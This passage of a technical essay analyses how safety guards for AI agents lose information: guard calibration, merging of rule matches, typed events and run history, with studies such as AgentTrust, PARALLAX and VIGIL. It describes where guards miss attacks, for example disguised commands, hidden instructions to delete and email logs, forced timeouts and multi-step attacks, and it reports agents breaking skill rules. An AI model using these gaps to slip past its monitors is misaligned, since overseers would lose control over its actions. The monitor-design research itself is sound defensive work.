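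This constraint rarely applies to software guards. A score takes up a few bytes, while an extra detector may require another run of a language model, so keeping the scores is usually better than cutting them to yes or no and adding detectors to compensate.

### Scores that are nearly binary before any cut

Passing on the score helps only if the score still contains the detail. A language-model guard usually computes its score from the probabilities it assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" as the next word. Whether the guard answers immediately or first writes out a chain of reasoning can greatly affect that score.

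Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared ResponseGuard, which produces a score without written reasoning, with the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-VL. Na measured calibration with *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. ResponseGuard's error was 4.3%, and a simple correction reduced it to 1.5%. GuardReasoner-VL gave scores of zero or one 99.8% of the time.

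A score pinned near either end of its range carries little more information than a yes-or-no verdict, even before anyone applies a threshold. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the reasoning guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful cases caught). Na doesn't give the equivalent figure for ResponseGuard, and the two guards differ in base models and training objectives, so this comparison alone cannot show that the reasoning caused the problem.

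A more controlled experiment does point to the reasoning as the cause. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, ran the same models with and without reasoning. For a version of Llama-3-8B trained to classify safety, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning generally improved accuracy at the usual 0.5 threshold. They also interrupted the reasoning after every word and read the score. The "unsafe" score for one harmless input rose from 9% to 99% by the end. Averaged over false positives, scores rose steadily too, so these mistakes ended up among the highest-scoring alarms. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, also reports far higher recall at a strict false-positive rate for LeanGuard, a text guard that doesn't reason, than for a reasoning guard.

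Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. On CovidQA, a test of whether answers are faithful to their source documents, Chegini and colleagues found that the model QwQ-32B reached 70.6% recall at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning, an example of soft fusion, gave 79.2%.

A model's stated numerical confidence is a poor substitute for its word probabilities. In tests by Chegini and colleagues, QwQ-32B without reasoning averaged 30.6% recall at the 1% limit with word probabilities, and 10.0% with stated confidence from 0 to 100. On five of the nine safety datasets, recall was zero with stated confidence. The two kinds of score mostly ranked inputs in a similar order, but a model tends to repeat a few round numbers when stating its confidence. If more than 1% of harmless inputs share the highest score, any threshold that flags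 something exceeds the limit.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Even a score with many intermediate values can mislead the next stage if it is poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on twelve datasets and found that several made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards with six general-purpose language models on the same items. The table gives average calibration errors from these and the other studies.

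| Study | Models | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---:|
| Liu and colleagues | six guards, judging prompts | 14.4% to 28.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | nine guards, judging replies | 11.4% to 28.0% |
| Lek and colleagues | thirteen guards | 8.8% to 25.8% |
| Hu | four guards (mean) | 13% |
| Hu | six general-purpose models (mean) | 20.5% |
| Na | ResponseGuard | 4.3% |

The datasets differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The two lowest figures come from developers who tested their own guards. The 8.8% figure is for LLaDA-Guard, which Lek and colleagues built to measure how well a text fits the label "unsafe" compared with "safe". Its score is an estimated log-likelihood ratio, which the fusion rules above require.

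An average calibration error can be much lower than the error on particular inputs. On BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless replies, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B had a calibration error of 32.3% in tests by Liu and colleagues and 26.6% in tests by Lek and colleagues. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) still reports 23% to 25% for it after extra training that improved the calibration of Llama Guard models by more than a third. Attacks can make calibration worse. On prompts written to get past safety measures, the guard WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

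Overconfidence is often easy to correct. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, which an engineer fits on labelled examples. Hu found that this reduced the general-purpose models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best constant for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which turns a raw score of 99% into 62% and 1% into 38%. If the next stage blocks anything scored above 10%, it would allow an input with a raw score of 1% but block the same input after correction.

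The correction keeps every score on the same side of 0.5 and in the same order, so it makes no difference to a pipeline that passes on only a yes-or-no verdict cut at 0.5. It also cannot restore a ranking that the model never produced. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good detection. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors among Hu's general-purpose models, but it missed 54% of harmful items.

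Ranking matters most when the next stage can send doubtful cases to a person. When Hu removed the least confident half of the cases, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. For ResponseGuard, Na found that the error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A stage that received only verdicts couldn't tell which cases were doubtful, and picking cases for review at random would leave the expected error rate on the rest unchanged.

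Some customers cannot get the full score. Hu could not obtain word probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini because its API does not expose them, so Hu had only the model's verdict and its stated confidence from 1 to 10.

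## Several labels or rule matches merged into one verdict

One input often triggers several rules or fits several labels. A merging rule has to reduce these findings to a single verdict before the next stage can act, and it determines which of them are kept.

### Common merging rules

Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that reads a password file, then downloads a script and runs it immediately. Two rules match. The earlier one in the list returns "warn" at medium severity because of the password file, and the later one returns "block" at critical severity because of the script. A separate classifier assigns a probability of 55% to the label "credential exposure" and 45% to "untrusted code".

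| Merging rule | Result | What the next stage cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Any match | flagged | which rules fired, how many and how severe they were |
| First match | warn | every match further down the list |
| Highest severity | block | the lesser matches and their number |
| Likeliest label | credential exposure | the probabilities of the other labels |

*Any match* is the simplest of these, and its false alarms accumulate. If a guard has 100 rules and each fires independently on 0.1% of harmless commands, the guard flags 9.5% of harmless commands. The next stage can't tell whether an alarm came from a rule that is nearly always right or one that is nearly always wrong.

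With *first match*, the order of the rules matters. A guard that stops at the first match never checks the remaining rules, so even a complete log can't contain their results. A new rule with a mild verdict near the top can therefore keep a severe rule below it from being applied. The order also lets rule writers make exceptions. For example, putting "allow deletions in `./build`" above "block recursive deletions" keeps the build folder deletable.

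Taking the *highest severity* gives the same result whatever order the matches come in. Duplicate rules don't change the result, and a new rule can raise it but never lower it. These properties are useful in a safety check, and Codex's rule of applying the most restrictive decision has them too. However, no exception can override a block, and less severe matches never add up to a more severe result. Five medium-severity matches can together be strong evidence of harm, like the three weak warnings in the previous section, but the merged result is "medium", as it would be for one match.

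### AgentTrust: 42 patterns, 170 rules, one verdict

AgentTrust, Yang's guard for agents' tool calls, keeps the highest severity at every merge. It first adds plainer variants of disguised shell commands, such as `rm -rf /` for `r=rm; $r -rf /`. It then searches every version for 42 text patterns covering files, shell commands, networks and credentials. Each match produces a structured *risk factor* with a category, a description, a severity, the matching text and sometimes a recommendation.

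Next, AgentTrust checks the action against 170 policy rules. Every rule has an identifier, a risk level from "none" to "critical" and a verdict (allow, warn, block or review). The most severe matching rule sets the verdict. The overall risk level is the highest that any pattern or rule assigns, and AgentTrust raises it if the action completes a known dangerous sequence. The rewriting step can reveal a danger but not hide one, because AgentTrust takes the maximum over all variants of a command.

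The rules that Yang lists as examples are enough to build two commands that end alike. (`chmod 777` lets every user on the machine change a file, and `sudo` runs a command with administrator rights.)

| | First command | Second command |
|---|---|---|
| Critical match | SH-004: pipes a downloaded script into a shell | SH-004: pipes a downloaded script into a shell |
| High matches | none | SH-003: `chmod 777`; NET-002: password in a web address |
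| Medium matches | none | SH-002: `sudo`; FS-003: reads a secrets file |
| Verdict | block | block |
| Risk level | critical | critical |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The confidence figure doesn't distinguish the two commands because it ignores the number of matches. It is 0.80 when only patterns or only policy rules match, 0.95 when both do, and 0.97 when AgentTrust detects a dangerous sequence.

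If the next stage only refuses the command, the four lesser matches make no difference. They matter if it tries to repair the command or investigate it. AgentTrust suggests saving a piped script, reading it and then running it. That would make the first command reasonably safe, but the second would still expose a password and open a file to every user. Someone may also need to change the password and find out how the agent got it.

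AgentTrust keeps these details. Its report has required fields for the matched policy rules, the risk factors and any dangerous sequences, and these fields appear in the console, JSON and Markdown outputs. A program can tell the two commands apart by reading those fields, but not from the verdict alone. A program that only decides whether to run the command uses even less information, since "allow" and "warn" both let it run while "block" and "review" both hold it back.

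AgentTrust returned the expected verdict in 95.0% of 300 test scenarios and the expected risk level in 73.7%. Yang wrote the scenarios, assigned the expected answers and used the scenarios to develop the rules. The figures therefore measure how well AgentTrust reproduces Yang's judgements, and may not indicate how well it performs elsewhere.

Much of the gap between the two figures comes from the merging. Yang's labelling guide assigns "allow" to the risk levels "none" and "low", "warn" to "medium", and "block" to both "high" and "critical". A guard that rates a critical command as high therefore still gives the correct verdict. In a separate run with four extra rules, AgentTrust got nine verdicts wrong (97.0% accuracy) and 73 risk levels wrong (75.7%), so at least 64 of the wrong risk levels came with a correct verdict. About 35 of the 73 risk-level errors confused high and critical.

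The 95.0% figure therefore doesn't justify passing on only the verdict, because a coarser answer is easier to get right. Confusing "high" with "critical" makes no difference to a stage that can only block or allow, but it means that a reviewer who works through blocked commands in order of risk will see some of them too late.

Yang also merged two detectors by keeping the more severe verdict. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, gave a second verdict on every action that the rules had not blocked. Adding the model reduced the number of dangerous actions let through from 7 of 129 (5.4%) to 1 (0.8%), but increased the number of harmless actions flagged from 3 of 133 (2.3%) to 12 (9.0%). The model alone let through 3 dangerous actions and flagged 10 harmless ones.

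Any merger by highest severity can only remove misses and add false alarms, however good the second detector is. It also hides disagreement. A "block" from the model alone looks the same as one on which the rules and the model would agree, although the model flagged some routine work, such as copying files to a staging server. In a pilot, Yang ran the model only when the rules gave "warn" or "review". This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added only about 30% as many false alarms as running it on every action, so the middle verdicts carried useful information about when to run the model.

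### Reporting only the likeliest label

A classifier that chooses among several labels usually gives each one a probability. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) analyses what happens when medical software passes on only the most probable label. Its main example is a hypothetical patient with chest pain. The table gives the probability of each possible cause and the risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days among patients who have that condition.

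| Cause | Probability | Risk with this cause | Deaths or cardiac arrests per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gastroesophageal disease (such as reflux) | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or skeletal pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 20 |
| All causes | 100% | | 55.7 |

Gastroesophageal disease is the likeliest cause, and a later stage that looks up its risk finds 0.1%. With $q_i$ for the probability of cause $i$ and $r_i$ for the risk among patients who have it, the full distribution gives

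$$R = \sum_i q_i r_i = 5.57\%,$$

which is more than fifty times as high. Aortic dissection has a probability of only 4%, but it accounts for over a third of the expected deaths and cardiac arrests. If an insurer pays for a scan when the risk is at least 2%, the patient gets the scan under the full distribution and is refused it under the label. A test of the classifier's accuracy would detect no problem, because gastroesophageal disease really is the likeliest cause.

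There are two separate errors here. One is that patients with very different risks can get the same label. Suppose three conditions carry risks of 1%, 2% and 90%, and two patients each have a 70% chance of having the first. The other 30% is for the second condition in patient A, whose overall risk is therefore 1.3%, and for the third in patient B, whose overall risk is 27.7%. Both patients are labeled with the first condition at 70% confidence.

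The other error is to attach the wrong risk to the label. The 1% in the risk table applies to patients who have the first condition, but some patients labelled with it have something worse. If patients like A and B are equally common, the average risk among labelled patients is 14.5%.

Humpherys and Jones separate the two errors in a formula. Let $C$ be the label, $S$ the risk calculated from all the probabilities, $T$ the risk looked up for the label, and $g(C)$ the true risk among patients who get that label. If $S$ is correct for patients with the same classifier output, then predicting outcomes with $T$ instead of $S$ raises the mean squared error by

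$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid C)\bigr]}_{\text{variation hidden inside the label}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(C)-T)^2\bigr]}_{\text{wrong risk attached to the label}}.$$

For patients A and B, the hidden variation contributes $0.132^2 \approx 0.0174$ and the wrong risk contributes $0.135^2 \approx 0.0182$.

A later stage that receives only labels can correct the wrong risk by recording what happens to labelled patients and then using 14.5% in place of 1%. It still can't recover the variation hidden by the label, because nothing it receives distinguishes A from B. With the insurer's 2% threshold, neither patient gets a scan at the looked-up risk of 1%, and both get one at the corrected 14.5%. B needs the scan, but A's risk of 1.3% is below the threshold. The corrected figure also has to be measured again whenever the mix of patients changes.

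For some cases the label is enough. Let $c$ be the likeliest label and $\tau$ the risk at which the decision changes. Taking the other labels into account can move the risk away from $r_c$ by at most

$$B = (1-q_c)\,\max_{i \ne c}|r_i - r_c|.$$

If $r_c$ is further than $B$ from $\tau$, the label and the full distribution lead to the same decision. Humpherys and Jones illustrate this with mammograms that a radiologist might call "probably benign" (1% risk of cancer in their example) or "low suspicion" (6%), using 2% as the threshold. When the model gives "probably benign" a probability of 90%, $B$ is 0.5 percentage points. The looked-up risk is one point below the threshold, so the decisions must agree. At 70%, $B$ is 1.5 points, so agreement is no longer guaranteed. The decisions do differ, because the full distribution gives a risk of 2.5%.

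The two calculations can also lead to the same decision when the guarantee doesn't apply. In the chest-pain example, $B$ is about 24 percentage points, far more than the distance from 0.1% to a threshold of 10%, but both 0.1% and 5.57% are below that threshold. An engineer can count how often the two decisions differ on past cases without knowing the outcomes, because both calculations need only the classifier's output and the risk table. But the count doesn't show which decision was right.

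Passing on a few labels with their probabilities can be as misleading as passing on one. Suppose the insurer receives only the two harmless diagnoses, which have a combined probability of 70%, and rescales them to add up to 100%. The calculated risk is then 0.1% again. If it receives only the three serious ones and rescales those, the calculated risk is about 18%. Reporting the missing probability as well avoids this. If the insurer knows that 30% belongs to unlisted causes with risks between 10% and 50%, it can work out that the patient's risk is between 3.1% and 15.1%. Both figures are above 2%, so it can approve the scan without seeing the full list.

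Carrying the probabilities forward is not always better than using the label. The calculation needs correct probabilities, and it also assumes that once the label is known, nothing else about the case affects the risk. Humpherys and Jones call this assumption *rigidity*. Write $p_i$ for the correct probability of label $i$, and $\delta_i$ for the difference between the risk in this particular case and the risk table's figure for label $i$. The true risk then differs from the calculated one by

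$$\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\,r_i + \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i,$$

and the second sum can be large even when every probability is correct.

An invented example with a coding agent shows how this can happen. A detector gives a command a 70% chance of being routine clean-up, which is harmful 1% of the time, and a 30% chance of being bulk data deletion, which is harmful 40% of the time. The risk calculated from the full distribution is 12.7%, so a guard that blocks above 10% would stop the command. But the command runs in a disposable copy of the system, where even bulk deletion is harmful only 1% of the time, so the true risk is 1%. A guard that used only the most likely label, routine clean-up, would estimate the risk at 1% and correctly allow the command.

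Guards for agents probably violate rigidity often. The risk of a "file deletion" depends on its target, as with rules A and B, and a more exact probability for that label doesn't identify the target. Humpherys and Jones give mathematical results and hypothetical cases, which show how these errors arise but not how often they change decisions in hospitals or elsewhere.

### Checks that produced no finding

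A detector gives no finding if it crashes, times out or never starts, and a rule gives none if it doesn't apply, as when a database rule is checked against a web request. If the only possible outputs are "safe" and "unsafe", the pipeline has to count each of these cases as one or the other.

Suppose 1% of commands are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. If the detector runs and raises no alarm, the chance of harm is about 0.1%. If it times out, the chance is still 1%, about ten times as high, and it could be far higher if attackers have learned to make the detector time out. A pipeline that reports "no alarm" in both cases hides this difference.

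AgentTrust returns "review" for ambiguous actions, but also when its optional language-model judge is unreachable or the guard itself fails. The explanation and a confidence of 0.3 mark the failures. An action that matches nothing gets "allow" by default, though operators can change this to "review". In one of Yang's scenarios, a command installs a software package whose name is a misspelling of a popular package's name, a common trick for spreading malicious code. AgentTrust has no list of package names to check against, so it returned "allow" with a risk level of "none", the same result as for a harmless `git status`.

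Designers of access-control systems met the same problem much earlier. XACML is a standard language for policies about who may do what with which data. In version 3.0, which the standards organisation OASIS maintains, one component evaluates the policies and another enforces the decision. According to OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), the evaluating component must return one of four values:

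- *Permit* and *Deny* are the two substantive decisions.
- *NotApplicable* means that no policy covers the request.
- *Indeterminate* means that the component could not reach a decision, for example because of an error or missing information.

A policy's author still has to use these values correctly. Suppose a hospital has one rule that permits doctors to read patient records and another that denies access to anyone whose account is suspended. If the directory that stores account status is offline, XACML by default treats the missing status as an empty list. The empty list doesn't match "suspended", so the deny rule evaluates to NotApplicable and a suspended doctor can read the records. If the author has set `MustBePresent` on the status, the deny rule evaluates to Indeterminate instead.

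XACML also records what a failed rule could have decided. A deny rule that fails gives Indeterminate{D}, a permit rule that fails gives Indeterminate{P}, and a failed policy that could have either permitted or denied gives Indeterminate{DP}. A *combining algorithm*, XACML's term for a merging rule, can then ignore failures that could not have changed the outcome.

Ramli, Nielson and Nielson's formal definition of XACML lists four standard algorithms for combining decisions. *First-applicable* takes the first match, but returns Indeterminate if a rule fails before any other has decided. *Deny-overrides* resembles highest severity, with Deny as the more severe decision, and *permit-overrides* does the same with Permit. *Only-one-applicable* returns Indeterminate when more than one policy covers the request, so it exposes a conflict that the others would resolve silently. XACML 3.0 also includes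 *deny-unless-permit*, which turns everything except a Permit into a Deny. The table shows the final decision for several pairs of rules.

| Result of one rule | Result of the other | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Deny-unless-permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | a permit rule failed | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit | a deny rule failed | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit |
| Deny | a permit rule failed | Deny | Indeterminate | Deny |
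| Permit | NotApplicable | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny |

The suspended doctor's case falls in the second row if the author has set `MustBePresent`, and in the fourth if not. Under deny-overrides, that setting changes the result from Permit to Indeterminate. Under permit-overrides, it doesn't change the result, because the permit would have overridden the deny rule even if that rule had worked.

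The final answer cannot include the letters in braces, so the enforcing component receives a plain Indeterminate, which doesn't show whether the failed rule could only have denied access. A *deny-biased* component refuses access unless the answer is Permit, and a *permit-biased* one allows access unless the answer is Deny. OASIS doesn't define how the basic type of component should respond to Indeterminate or NotApplicable.

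Even a deny-biased component can use the distinction between a denial and missing information. When information is missing, the standard lets the evaluating component name the attributes it needs, and the enforcing component can resubmit the request with those values added. A plain Deny would not show that resubmitting might help. The evaluating component may withhold the names for security reasons, since they reveal something about the policy.

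An aircraft warning system shows what can happen when an invalid measurement and a normal one produce the same output. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew members, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French investigators, ice crystals first blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft later stalled.

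An aircraft stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air, is too steep for them to produce enough lift. The stall warning on this Airbus A330 sounded when the highest valid angle reading passed a threshold. If all three airspeed readings were below 60 knots, the system treated all the angle readings as invalid and the warning could not sound. The designers included this cut-off because the sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle, and unreliable readings at low airspeed might set off false warnings.

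But the warning had only two states, sound and silence, and silence could mean either that the angle was normal or that the system had classed every angle reading as invalid. The speed display avoided this ambiguity by showing a flag marked "SPD" in place of an invalid speed. The pilots had no direct display of the angle of attack, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, so they could not check which was true.

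The longest continuous stall warning began at 2:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. Within seconds the speed readings became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The recording ended less than three minutes later. The 60-knot rule could also make the right response seem wrong, because lowering the nose, which is how a pilot recovers from a stall, could bring the measured speed back above 60 knots and restart the warning. Raising the nose could silence it again.

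It is hard to judge how much the silence contributed. According to AVweb, the pilots did not mention the warning even while it was sounding. BEA also lists control inputs that destabilised the flight path and the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. According to Flying magazine, the investigators recommended better crew training and a review of how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds.

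## Actions reduced to types and histories dropped between steps

An agent can read the same file by running `cat notes.txt` in a shell, calling a dedicated file-reading tool, or naming the file in one field of a larger request. A policy that listed every such method would be long and still miss some. Designers therefore convert each call into a *typed event*, such as "read file", so that one rule covers them all.

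Checking a safety rule against an abstract event works only if the event includes everything the rule depends on. Nobody can enforce a rule against reading password files if the event omits the file's name. Enforcing a rule that an agent must back up a folder before deleting it also requires a record of earlier steps.

### What a type leaves out

The first tier of PARALLAX, the guard that Fokou describes, relies only on an action's type and target. It compares the type and path with a list of actions to deny, then a list of actions to send to a particular later tier, and then a list of actions to allow. For example, one rule denies reading, writing or deleting anything in the folder that holds a user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. These checks take less than a millisecond. If no rule matches, the action goes to the second tier.

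Shell commands don't fit this scheme well. `cat ~/.ssh/id_rsa` prints a private key, but its type is "execute command" rather than "read file", so the rule that protects the key folder doesn't match it. The harmless `make build` has the same type. Fokou's example policy therefore sends every shell command to the second tier, which checks the command itself using 37 text patterns and a trained classifier. PARALLAX fills in variables and abbreviations before applying the patterns. Of 280 test attacks, the first tier stopped 43, the second stopped 163, and a language model or a person stopped the rest.

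The table gives invented pairs of cases that look the same if only the types survive.

| Lost detail | Events by type | Acceptable case | Dangerous case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | change permissions | `chmod 600 key` (only the owner can read it) | `chmod 777 key` (every user can change it) |
| Target | upload file | to the company's own server | to an unknown address |
| Success or failure | back up, delete original | the backup succeeded | the backup failed |
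| Output | check version, deploy | the version is recent enough | the version is too old |
| Link between steps | validate file, use file | the same file both times | validated one file, used another |

A guard can spot a dangerous argument or target by looking at a single event. In the other three pairs, whether the last action is acceptable or dangerous depends on an earlier action, so a guard that examines each action separately cannot distinguish the two cases in each pair, even if it sees every argument of the current call.

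A recorded target must also stay up to date. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files, defining the correct result of each edit in advance. When edits identified their targets by line number and the file had since shifted by one line, 99.1% changed the wrong lines without producing an error. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never changed the wrong place, but after the code had moved or its indentation had changed, only 17.6% succeeded, and the rest failed with an error that the agent could act on.

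The quoted text was fully reliable only because the editing tool made no change when the text occurred more than once. With a tool that edited the first match, 2.0% of edits silently went to the wrong place. A guard that approves a change to "lines 40 to 52" has the same problem if the file changes between the approval and the edit.

### Moving the missing detail into the state

A guard can keep a short summary of the run instead of every argument and past event, provided the summary contains whatever the action types omit. Baheri and Wei (2026) state this condition explicitly in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, where any dependence that the action leaves out "must appear in the abstract state".

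Their guard is a filter between an agent and its tools. It receives the type of the proposed call and a few yes-or-no facts about the run so far, and it allows or forbids each type depending on those facts. In their test file system, there are six actions: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt. Four facts describe the state:

- whether the agent is in a protected directory
- whether it has permission to write
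- whether it has obtained confirmation
- whether it has issued a destructive call

Sending a file can be harmless or can complete an attack, depending on whether the agent deleted something first. A record that a destructive call occurred preserves this one fact from the run's history, so the filter can treat the two cases differently without access to the deletion.

Write $h_t$ for the full transcript at step $t$, $s_t$ for the facts extracted from it, and $a_t$ for the action type. The facts are sufficient for this method if

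$$P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

This is the Markov property from the discussion of information theory, applied to successive steps of a run.

Baheri and Wei test the condition by checking whether the same action, given the same facts, tends to have different results after different previous states. With all four facts, none of the 15 testable combinations showed a dependence on the previous state. Without the fact about confirmation, 4 of 7 did. The test can expose a missing fact, but it can't prove that a list of facts is complete, because it covers only situations that occur in the logs and only one step of history.

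They also calculate how much a missing detail can raise their upper limit on the probability of harm. If the omitted history can change the probabilities of the next state by at most $\eta$, adding up the absolute changes over all possible next states, the limit rises by at most $T\eta/2$ over $T$ steps. Runs in their file system last up to ten steps, so an $\eta$ of only 0.01 could add five percentage points, which is the entire risk they were willing to accept.

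However, a very coarse state can be enough when its facts are well chosen. Baheri and Wei ran seven agents behind the same filter, 150 times each. In 39 of the 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The filter reduced the share of runs in which a language model with 7 billion parameters caused harm from 20.7% to zero, and the model completed its task just as often (55.3%). The filter blocked only the 39 deletions prompted by the hidden instruction. The other six agents also caused no harm behind the filter. But the environment was small, and the researchers designed both its hazards and the facts that reveal them. A real system may need many more facts.

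### VIGIL keeps the sequence of events

Choosing a few facts in advance isn't always possible, especially when an agent uses tools from many suppliers with different rules. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the sequence of typed events. It is for agents that use *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A language model translates a skill's written rules into a formal policy. A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true together, then checks the policy against the recorded events.

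Each event has four parts:

- the action
- the arguments, stored under names such as `file` or `target`
- whether the action succeeded or failed
- a limited portion of the output

VIGIL also preserves the order of events. Naming the arguments lets a rule refer to the file being read however the agent wrote the call, since two tools may list the same arguments in different orders.

Li and colleagues give an example, based on a real run, in which an agent processes dashcam video to find moving objects for a self-driving car. The camera moves with the car, so one tool first estimates the camera's motion, $M$. Another tool uses $M$ to align successive frames and then marks whatever still appears to move. Under the rules, the agent must validate $M$ before any tool uses it.

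In this run, the agent passes $M$ to the next tool without validating it. It later runs a validation tool on the final output, which passes because its format is correct. But if $M$ is wrong, a pedestrian may have been marked as part of the static background, and the car's planner will not try to avoid them.

A check that only looks for an event of type "validate" would accept this run. A check that also requires validation to come before use would catch it, but would accept a run in which the agent validated some other item first. VIGIL requires the item to be the same in both events. For every event $e$ that uses a motion estimate, there must be an earlier event $e'$ such that

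$$e'[\text{action}] = \text{validate} \quad\text{and}\quad e'[\text{target}] = e[\text{transform}].$$

Here the event that aligns the frames has $M$ as its `transform` argument, and no earlier event validates $M$, so VIGIL blocks the alignment and reports which event broke the rule.

The output of an earlier step can matter just as much. Under a skill published by the data company Databricks, the agent must stop if its command-line tool is missing or too old. In one run, the version check did not return an acceptable version, but the agent used the tool anyway. If the event recorded only "check version" and not its result, the agent would appear to have followed the rule.

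### What VIGIL's results can show

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded agent runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, two systems that check each proposed action separately, and with a language model that read each whole run before judging it. The table also includes two versions of VIGIL, each with one component removed. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

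| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 95.8% | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 | 66.7% | 90.6% | 76.8% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 47.2% | 73.9% | 57.6% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 55.6% | 46.0% | 50.3% |
| VIGIL without argument values | 46 | 13 | 63.9% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| VIGIL without structured translation | 65 | 10 | 90.3% | 86.7% | 88.4% |

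VIGIL's F1 score was 15.8 points higher than that of its strongest competitor, a language-model judge. The judge missed 24 violations even though it had the full record of each run, so keeping the detail was not enough to catch every violation. Without argument values, VIGIL caught about as many violations as the judge, which had them.

One reduced version of VIGIL removed argument values from events. This lowered recall by 31.9 percentage points, but it also restricted the policies, since a rule can't set a condition on a value that no event contains. The other version kept the policy language but removed a structured intermediate form that the language model uses to translate written rules, which lowered recall by 5.5 points. Li and colleagues report no version that keeps the full events but uses a simpler policy language, and none that removes only the order of events, only the success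 or failure of each action, or only the outputs. Their results are good evidence that arguments matter, but they can't show how much of VIGIL's advantage comes from its richer events and how much from its policy language.

The choice of runs probably favours VIGIL too. Li and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the recorded sequence, and they discarded runs without enough evidence to decide. This makes the labels more reliable, but it means the 95.8% recall applies only to violations that leave a visible record. On two other test sets, where a single action usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's F1 score was only 0.1 and 0.3 points above the next best. History seems to help mainly with rules that connect several steps.

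In one violation that VIGIL missed, the agent ran a script called `secure_archive.py`, which created an archive and immediately deleted the original file. The policy required an integrity check between these two steps, but VIGIL recorded only that the agent had run a script. PARALLAX has a similar weakness because it checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents.

A skill restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model dropped the word "bulk" when it translated this policy rule. VIGIL then wrongly flagged an agent for rescheduling a single meeting, although the event representing that action was complete and correct.

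### Leaving history out on purpose

Claude Code withholds the output of earlier commands from its classifier to protect it from hostile text. PARALLAX goes further and judges each action without the agent's conversation, because an attacker may spread an attack over many harmless-looking messages that gradually make a dangerous action seem normal. Approving one action does not affect how the next is judged. When PARALLAX consults a language model, that model receives only the action type and the content of the call.

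Some actions are hard to judge without context. In its default setting, PARALLAX blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The language model had approved the three attacks that got through, including a deletion in a temporary folder and an `env` command, which prints settings that often contain passwords. A stricter setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou attributes 14 of those false alarms to a classifier trained on a different kind of text, and the other four to the language model's lack of context.

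PARALLAX does carry one kind of information from step to step. When the agent reads a file, the guard assigns its contents one of four sensitivity levels, from public to restricted, and the level stays with the data. If the agent later tries to send restricted data over the network, PARALLAX can block the transfer, even though reading the file and making a network request are both routine. This preserves a useful part of the history without showing the guard the conversation. Sensitivity levels would not help with the dashcam example, however, because they don't indicate whether anyone has validated the data.

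### Abstractions that cover every real behaviour

An abstraction is *sound* if it includes everything the real system could do. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer analyse a method in which engineers divide a system's states into cells. The model includes a transition from one cell to another if at least one state in the first can lead to a state in the second. The method is sound, so it never certifies an unsafe system as safe. But the same rule can give the model unsafe paths that the real system never takes, and these cause false alarms.

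Suppose a program copies a folder to a backup and then deletes the original. Deleting the original loses data only if the backup was cut short. A coarse model might combine complete and incomplete backups into one state, "backup exists". To be sound, the model must allow for the data being either safe or lost after the deletion, so it can't certify the program, even if the program always completes the backup before it deletes anything. Separating the two states would remove this false alarm.

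An unsound version might include only the usual outcome, in which the data are safe. It would certify the program even if a full disk sometimes stopped the backup before it finished. A guard makes the same mistake when it allows every "file deletion" because most deletions are harmless.

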